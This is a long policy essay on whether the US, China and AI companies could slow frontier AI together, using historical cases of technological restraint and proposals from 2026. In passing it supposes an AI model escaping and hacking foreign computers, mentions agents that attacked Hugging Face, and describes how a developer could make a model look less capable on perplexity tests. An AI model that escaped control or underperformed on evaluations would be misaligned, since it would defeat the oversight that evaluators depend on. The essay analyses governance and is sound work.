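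Chips are still America's main advantage. Werner argued in 2024 that Chinese developers probably knew how to build the best models about as well as American developers did, but lacked the hardware. She thought they could still train advanced models on older chips, though less efficiently. China was then about a year behind on public tests. In November 2026 Amodei put China's lag at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. So two more years of export controls haven't widened the gap, although it might have closed without them.

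### The hotline

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

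Beijing confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). China later called dialogue with America an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

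The dialogue between the United States and China came "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report from November, reports that Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also covers a speech in which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

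A week after the speech, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met again in Shenzhen. When Bessent came back, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

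The hotline would be useful in either kind of game. If an American model escaped and started breaking into Chinese computers, even a government determined to win the race would want to explain that this was an accident and not an attack. So the agreement to set up a hotline is very weak evidence about whether either side would slow down.

A warning could still change rivals' incentives to race by changing what officials believe. If Beijing warned Washington that a Chinese AI model had escaped, American officials would have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But they would also learn from the warning how capable the AI was. In the game-theoretic model by Armstrong and colleagues, that sort of knowledge leads rivals to cut corners on safety.

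### If America slowed down first

The best evidence that China would keep building AI if American companies stopped is that it has reasons that don't depend on America, such as better factories and a stronger army. Alibaba wants superintelligence and has the money to pursue it, and Chinese governments were funding a chip industry long before the export controls. China is also behind, so it could gain a great deal by continuing while the leader paused. It has not publicly promised to pause too.

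America could lose its lead by slowing down even if China didn't speed up. Suppose America is nine months ahead and halves its pace, while China keeps going as fast as America used to. China closes the gap by half a month every month and draws level after 18 months. By then, America has made the progress it would otherwise have made in nine months, so slowing down has gained it nine months. If America slowed down more sharply, China would catch up sooner, and the gain would still be nine months.

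America can therefore delay its own progress by no more than its lead without falling behind. On Amodei's figures, that lead is usually a year at most, and he wanted a delay of a year or two. To delay for two years without falling behind, America would need China to slow down as well, either because it agreed to or because it couldn't get enough chips. America might have a little longer if Chinese developers still depend on its methods.

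Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the value of such a lead was a reason to race, because America could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead if it needed more time to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China wouldn't attack first and that America would choose to use its lead for safety. Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests that some developers would, but Trump's remark about preserving American leadership suggests that the government might not let them give up much of the lead.

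Building a lead now to allow for caution later can also leave less time to prepare, because a country usually gets ahead by making the technology arrive sooner. If America races for two years and brings dangerous AI forward by a year, then uses a nine-month lead to be careful, everyone has three months less to prepare than if America had never raced.

The evidence that China would reciprocate is mostly what it hasn't done. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither China nor America has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat America to superintelligence. Chinese companies also publish models that anyone can download. A government that thought those models were about to produce a decisive weapon would probably have stopped their release, although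 giving models away also helps Chinese companies win users from American ones.

This is fairly good evidence that China isn't sprinting, but weaker evidence that it would slow down, because a country can move steadily towards very capable AI without thinking of it as a race. China may also be holding back only because it is short of chips. If so, America's recent decisions to sell it better ones should reveal more about its intentions, because if China were racing, it would use them in its largest training runs.

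China's intentions could also change. Werner warned that if Chinese leaders came to fear permanent subjection to the West and thought they couldn't catch up, they might try to stop everyone else by disrupting advanced chip production, much of which is in Taiwan.

China seems unlikely to slow down just because America did so first. It might well match a modest slowdown that it could verify, since it would avoid the same disasters as America and keep the ordinary benefits of AI. Its decision would depend heavily on the terms. Amodei welcomed the hotline and wants America to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The controls would make it safer for America to slow down, but they would also make the offer less attractive to China, because a slowdown that preserved the gap would keep China in second place. To accept, Chinese leaders would have to fear a disaster more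 than they minded staying behind.

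## Whether valuable technologies have been held back before

If America and China slowed AI development together, both would give up progress they expect to be very valuable. Many people doubt that rivals ever do this. Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint works only if a technology has a good substitute or takes decades to pay off, and they use this rule to explain the limits on nuclear power and human cloning. Their examples of failure include Catholic monarchies' attempts to control the printing press and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded by taking the designs abroad.

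By failure they mean that somebody eventually builds the technology, even if governments delay it. The table sorts seven cases by their rule.

| Technology | Substitute | Quick, large advantage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Scientists paused some experiments for seven months, then worked under strict rules |
| Human cloning | For most would-be parents | No | No confirmed birth |
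| Heritable gene editing | For most would-be parents | No | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | For nuclear powers | Doubtful | Most countries gave them up, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Only an ally's protection | Yes | Nine countries have them, and more than 20 others considered them |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | No | America cancelled its own in 1971 |
| Strong encryption | No | Yes | American export controls collapsed |

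The rule fits most of these cases. It fits recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons least well, because restraint achieved something in both even though the advantage was large.

### A pause that scientists observed

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless gut bacterium into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. On 26 July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on such experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but *The recombinant DNA controversy*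 (1995), by Berg and Singer, two of the conference's organisers, reports that everyone complied.

Although the moratorium is famous, it was narrow and lasted only seven months. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, explains that it covered only experiments that gave bacteria a resistance they didn't already have and experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules.

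The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. For the most dangerous experiments, researchers had to work behind airlocks and shower on their way out. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Politicians proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH didn't need one, because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) adds that private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

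Commercial pressure was already strong. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on work by Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Several laboratories then raced to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH hadn't yet certified. After they discovered the breach, they kept working with the results for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Boyer's company, Genentech, built an artificial insulin gene, which the rules didn't cover, and won the race in 1978. Yi suggests that without Asilomar somebody else might have won.

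By 1995 scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and the NIH had long since relaxed its rules. The 1974 moratorium on some of these experiments was therefore probably unnecessary, but nobody could have known that at the time, and it slowed research only briefly.

This is the best precedent for what AI developers proposed in 2026. Competitors who expected large rewards from a technology, and had no substitute for it, held back together while they worked out how to proceed safely. But they held back for only months, they belonged to a fairly small academic community, and most depended on one agency for funding. They never intended to give the technology up.

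### Cloned and edited children

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Most countries soon condemned or banned human cloning, and almost thirty years later nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the bans worked simply because very few people want the technology. If he is right, we can learn little about AI from cloning, because a great many people want AI.

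Heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA a child will pass on, is a harder test because some parents want it to avoid passing on a disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to resist HIV. Another woman was pregnant with a third edited child. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Soni, 2024) says that no Chinese law prohibited gene editing at the time, so the authorities charged He with practising medicine without a licence. He was sentenced to three years in prison. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that China later outlawed the implantation of edited embryos. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it.

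One scientist's breach, which produced three children with an edited gene, led to stricter rules rather than a race to copy him. This counts against the view that any agreement collapses once somebody breaks it. But no company lost customers and no army fell behind because of his breach, whereas a developer that broke a pause on AI could start taking its rivals' customers within weeks.

The restraint may now be weakening. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". In June 2026 scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and others feared that this could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). A New York start-up called Origin Genomics hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making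 gene-edited babies is illegal*). The bans have held while editing was too dangerous for almost anyone to want to use it on a child, and they will be much harder to maintain if it becomes safe.

### Germs and bombs

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969 and had the weapons destroyed. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It took effect in March 1975 and now has 188 member states. But it has no provisions for verifying compliance, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify.

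The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, until it was the largest in history and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the leak only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. One Soviet motive seems to have been a belief that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon had in fact given up the weapons, but he had no way to prove it.

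Even so, in the treaty's first fifty years nobody documented a case of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. Barnett and colleagues could explain this by their rule, since nuclear powers already had something more destructive, and germs are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the army that uses them. That helps explain Nixon's decision but makes the Soviet one more puzzling, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. A substitute makes restraint easier, but a government that distrusts its rival may still want both weapons.

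In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and South Africa dismantled six bombs it had already built. In a 1968 treaty, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire one and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Sandberg points out that the scientific secrets got out. The materials and equipment were much easier to restrict, and he thinks political pressure did more than the law. These measures did not stop North Korea, which withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

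Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint because several countries built them. That is fair if the question is whether any country would build them. But a world with nine nuclear powers is much safer than one with 25, and the number stayed low because of decisions that people who call AI inevitable tend to overlook.

Many of the countries that gave up their nuclear weapons programmes had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which was a partial substitute for having their own weapons. The leading powers never gave up their programmes. Nuclear history is therefore good evidence that countries can stop a dangerous technology from spreading, but much weaker evidence that the leading countries will stop developing it.

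### An airliner and a secret code

In 1963 Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, a few months after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. Boeing won the contract and the government paid most of the cost. Supporters said that if America dropped out, it would hand the market to the Europeans and the Soviets, much as people now argue that a country that stops building AI would cede ground to its rivals. Opponents objected to the expense, to sonic booms and to possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion, the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding the project.

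The Europeans carried on, and Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French state airlines bought it. America had also shrunk the market by banning civil supersonic flights over its land in 1973. Meanwhile, Boeing sold large numbers of its slower and cheaper 747. America lost little by dropping out except the money it had already spent.

The supersonic airliner fits the rule well, since ordinary jets were a good substitute. But this was less clear in 1963, when the government thought supersonic flight important enough to subsidise. The case therefore also illustrates Drago's complaint that determinists can decide in hindsight what was decisive.

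Encryption is the clearest example of a failed attempt to hold a technology back. The United States classified strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it and often sold foreigners a version with keys short enough to break. In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials with a warrant decrypt them. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, for three years before dropping the case. The export rules covered software but not books, so MIT Press printed his code as a book and people abroad scanned it.

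Barnett and colleagues say that the government's efforts collapsed within five years. Sandberg blames the ease of copying computer code and the growth of trade over the internet. The controls also did some lasting harm, because the weak export keys remained in some software, and researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could still exploit them.

### The cases nobody remembers

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that many people at the time thought inevitable. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A few famous cases can't show how often restraint works. His wider survey lists about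 160 candidate cases, many of which still need further analysis.

Cases in which people held back a valuable technology are easy to miss because abandoned technologies leave few traces. Suppose people have considered 100 powerful and dangerous technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40. If historians notice nine in ten of the built technologies but only one in ten of the abandoned ones, they will know of 54 that were built and four that were abandoned. They will conclude that people hold back about 7% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

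Somebody who collects cases of restraint may include technologies that disappeared for other reasons. A 1977 treaty, for instance, prohibits the military from using weather modification to cause serious damage, but the methods available were unreliable anyway. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries seem a simpler explanation. And 160 cases don't give a rate of restraint unless we also know how many such technologies there were in total. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, goes too far in treating examples like these as proof that inevitability is a choice. They prove that people can sometimes choose, but whether they can in a particular case depends on the technology and on who wants it.

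The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases it has investigated. One is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, which the group values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Another is nuclear power, which some countries rejected, losing $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to get results sooner. The group estimates that using them in the COVID-19 pandemic would have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives.

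If these estimates are even roughly right, a huge incentive isn't always enough to get a technology used, and restraint can be a terrible mistake. But much of the benefit of a cooler climate or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the whole world, so a country that held back didn't fall far behind its rivals. AI's benefits go more to whoever has it. However, an AI catastrophe would hit the developers too, which gives them a selfish reason for restraint that the group's definition leaves out.

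### Racing against nobody

The fear of a German bomb that helped start the Manhattan Project was mistaken. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build one in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the workers and materials. The Americans didn't know this, and in 1944 they spent 0.4% of their national income on the Manhattan Project.

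The Bulletin article still defends the American scientists' decision to press ahead in 1942, given what they knew. That seems fair, since even a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bombs would have justified a great deal of expense. It is harder to explain why they carried on after November 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage.

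Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, decided that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he left at the end of the year. Security officials suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. No other scientist left for that reason. Rotblat later wrote that many stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

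A mistaken belief about Germany helped to start the Manhattan Project, but correcting the belief didn't stop it. By then the project had laboratories, thousands of staff, an almost finished weapon and another enemy. This suggests that evidence about China's intentions would have influenced American AI companies more in 2017, before they had built most of their data centres, than it would now. The project also helped to create a nuclear competitor, because Soviet spies stole its designs and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

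The missile gap that Winner mentioned began as an intelligence forecast. In the late 1950s American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Army and Navy were more sceptical, but their doubts had little influence. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans about forty.

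The correction again came too late to change much. America had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles in place by 1967. The Soviet Union built up its own force, partly in response, and by 1970 had more intercontinental missiles than America. The missile gap of 1958 did not exist, but acting on the belief in it helped create a real one, much as Merton would have expected. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear planning at the research organisation RAND, later described his part in the build-up as the greatest mistake of his life.

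Governments also underestimate their rivals. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in 1953, but they tested one that August. These cases therefore suggest that a government should put a lot of effort into finding out whether its rival is racing, ideally early, rather than assume it isn't.

Finding out what a rival is building may be harder with AI. By 1961 the United States could use satellites to look for missile sites, but a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are being used for. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist.

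### Where AI differs

Sandberg concludes from his list of bans that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the rules. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. He adds that none of the bans he studied was completely effective.

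Training a frontier AI model takes vast numbers of chips, which are expensive and hard to obtain, like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. But the finished model is a file that anyone can copy if it gets out, like encryption software. Governments therefore have a much better chance of holding back the next model than of recalling a published one, though that chance shrinks as training costs fall.

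AI developers can also earn money before they reach their final goal. Maas notes that voluntarily abandoned projects often faced long, uncertain development, with nothing profitable to sell until the end. An unfinished supersonic airliner earned nothing, so the Senate could cancel the project without taking a product away from anyone. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next, and customers come to depend on it.

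The buildings where developers train AI are easy to see, which makes restraint easier, but the work inside them is hard to observe. Biology has the same problem, because one laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no system for checking compliance, and secretly kept making them.

AI's military value mostly makes restraint harder. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, but a general who gave up the best AI would have nothing comparable to fall back on. In a reply to Sharpe, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, points out that a country can cut its nuclear arsenal a long way and still deter an attack. He thinks America would lose much more if it slowed down AI alone and China drew level, including the spare time it might need to make its systems safe. But soldiers have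 little use for a weapon they can't control, which was one of the drawbacks of biological weapons. An AI system that officials didn't trust to obey them would be worth less to an army, however capable it was.

The small number of countries involved is more encouraging. Only two are in the AI race, and Borretti adds that even the whole of Europe doesn't count. By contrast, North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, managed to build nuclear weapons. An agreement on frontier AI would need fewer signatures than the nuclear treaty did. But no single body pays for AI research as the NIH paid for biology. An agreement would also have to restrain the two leading countries themselves, whereas the nuclear powers mostly asked other countries to do without a weapon they kept.

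## Whether developers and governments can slow down together

If competition is the only reason AI developers race, a credible agreement to slow down should let them stop. If they carried on anyway, they must have had other reasons, such as money or curiosity. Nobody has offered them such an agreement yet. But during 2026 AI companies, their employees, the White House and two members of Congress all put forward plans for restraining AI, and some of the companies began to act on theirs.

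### What people have proposed

In June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics and said recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". In January Amodei had called powerful AI probably inevitable, so by the summer Anthropic's position was that people could still stop AI from improving itself unchecked, even though they couldn't prevent AI itself.

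In July employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because the world didn't yet have them, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down.

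John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else does. In an assurance game, this can determine whether developers hold back, because a developer that would gladly do so with the others needs to know that they would too. Sutskever, who also signed, thought pacing would work only if countries did it together, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

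Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they could report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News, he thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach, that an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and that a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

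In November he outlined a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises its five parts:

- Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers could block a model's release and also its training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
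- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block training matters because recursive self-improvement happens inside companies. If the law covered only releases, a company could keep a dangerous model to itself and spend months using it to build a more dangerous one.

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal on the same day, 30 November. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to loosen them as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that took away humanity's control over its future. But as Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies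 obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A definition broad enough to cover superintelligence before it is built may also cover products that people already use, as the article's title suggests. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

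### What they have done

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

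The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord" (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire auditors. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives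 Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

| Step | What people had done by early December 2026 | What they had only promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them | OpenAI said it would do the same |
| Auditors and safety teams | Six companies had signed the accord | The companies were to have both by 31 December |
| Waiting before new models help with research | Anthropic had adopted a 14-day rule | A law requiring 60 to 90 days |
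| Delaying a model | Anthropic had put off pretraining its next one in November | It would start in January at the earliest |
| Shared limits on capability | OpenAI and Anthropic had published scores for their models | A first limit |
| Banning superintelligence | Sanders and Casar had introduced a bill | Congress had not passed it |
| Cooperation with China | The two governments had agreed on a hotline and talks | Neither had offered to slow down |

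Everything companies and governments have agreed on concerns monitoring, and none of it limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The slowdowns in 2026, including OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay, came from companies acting alone. So nobody has yet tested whether an agreement to slow down would remove the pressure to race.

Some of Anthropic's steps also have little to do with pace. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. This protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic's researchers can still use an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes a move of more than 100 staff to safety work. This probably does more to slow the company down, because the group includes several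 of its most senior capability researchers. Parekh notes that Amodei calls all these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### How a waiting period works

Anthropic's rule requires its researchers to wait 14 days after a model that advances the frontier finishes training before they use it to make later models more capable. They can use it for safety and security work straight away. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer.

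A two-week wait before each new model would make little difference now but could slow development considerably if AI research sped up. Suppose a company needs 120 days to produce each model and can do nothing useful while it waits. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days, or by about 12%. If AI researchers later cut the work to 10 days, the same wait would more than double the cycle, to 24 days. However fast the research became, a 14-day wait would limit the company to 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four.

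A waiting period therefore has the most effect on the runaway improvement that Amodei fears, and burdens companies little if it never happens. But researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so the real delay would be shorter than in the example. The rule also limits how often a company can take a step, but not how big the step is. And Amodei's proposed law would apply only to "significantly" more capable models, so a company might produce a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never have to wait. To prevent this, the law would need a measure of capability.

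### What to measure

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers promise not to pass "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, explains that perplexity is a score for how well a model guesses the next piece of text, and lower is better.

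By the standard definition, a model that always gives the correct next word a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4, the same as picking at random from four words. A model that always gave the correct word a 100% chance would score 1, the lowest possible score. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI scored GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and its latest models below 0.8, so the company must be using another scale, probably a logarithmic one. Over that small drop, its models went from fluent conversation to expert hacking and new results in mathematics. A limit on perplexity would therefore have to be very precise, and every company would have to test its models on the same text.

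Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a company can track while a model is still training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

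The last objection seems the most serious. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, but reinforcement learning can make it much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face, without appearing to break its promise.

Cheating would be simple too. A company close to a limit would want its model to look less capable on tests. It could halve the probability its model gives to every correct word during the test, which would double the standard perplexity score, where higher is worse, without making the model any less capable. Evaluators would probably notice if they could run the model themselves, but they would not if they had only the company's figures.

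Pachocki asked for other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan didn't reject shared limits. The two companies now disagree about how to measure capability, which is a more practical disagreement than the one they had a year earlier. However, neither has said what level of capability would be too high, and choosing that limit will probably be harder than choosing how to measure it.

### Catching and punishing cheats

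Evaluators working inside a company could learn things that tests of a finished model would not reveal, by checking records of what each group of chips was doing, asking researchers which models they were using, and reading the plans for the next training run. According to ABC News, Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would follow. But an evaluator in San Francisco may not know about a second project in another city. The line between safety research and capability research is also often unclear, since a better way to monitor a model may also help its developers improve it.

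Detection is also of limited use without a penalty. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by secretly breaking a limit, and would lose that gain and pay a fine if evaluators caught it. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance were four in five, a fine of just over $2.5 billion would be enough. Companies that break the White House accord risk only embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws later.

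No fine would deter a company that expected to win the whole market, or one that expected to go bankrupt unless it cheated. Amodei's outline handles this better than the accord does, because testers could stop the training and remove the gain. A regulator that blocks a training run also doesn't have to wait for harm and then prove who caused it.

In an assurance game, penalties matter less than reports that everyone trusts. The companies say they would hold back if their rivals did. They could show they mean it by supporting penalties, since a company that intends to keep its promise loses little from a law that punishes breaking it. Amodei has partly done this by proposing that testers have power over his own company.

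### When competitors make an agreement

American antitrust law discourages competitors from cooperating because cooperation usually leads to higher prices or worse products. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to improve their models more slowly, they could appear to be agreeing to sell worse products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised.

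Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court wouldn't accept an argument that competition itself was unreasonable. In 1969 the government sued the big American carmakers and accused them of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution, and they settled. A regulator who remembered that case might reasonably suspect selfish motives when AI companies met to discuss going slower.

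Altman says OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety, while Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. They may both be right. Each company can lawfully decide by itself to let in evaluators, wait 14 days or delay a model, even if its rivals then do the same. Companies take a legal risk when they promise one another to do so. Even a public offer to slow down if a rival does could look to a lawyer like an invitation to collude, and an assurance game requires this kind of offer.

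Congress could remove the antitrust problem by passing the limits into law, and competitors are generally free to lobby for a law together. The White House could also help. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force is headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The chairman's approval would reassure the companies, though the Justice Department, the states or an unhappy customer could still sue. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private deal between developers, but not to a slowdown that the government orders.

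### Controlling the chips

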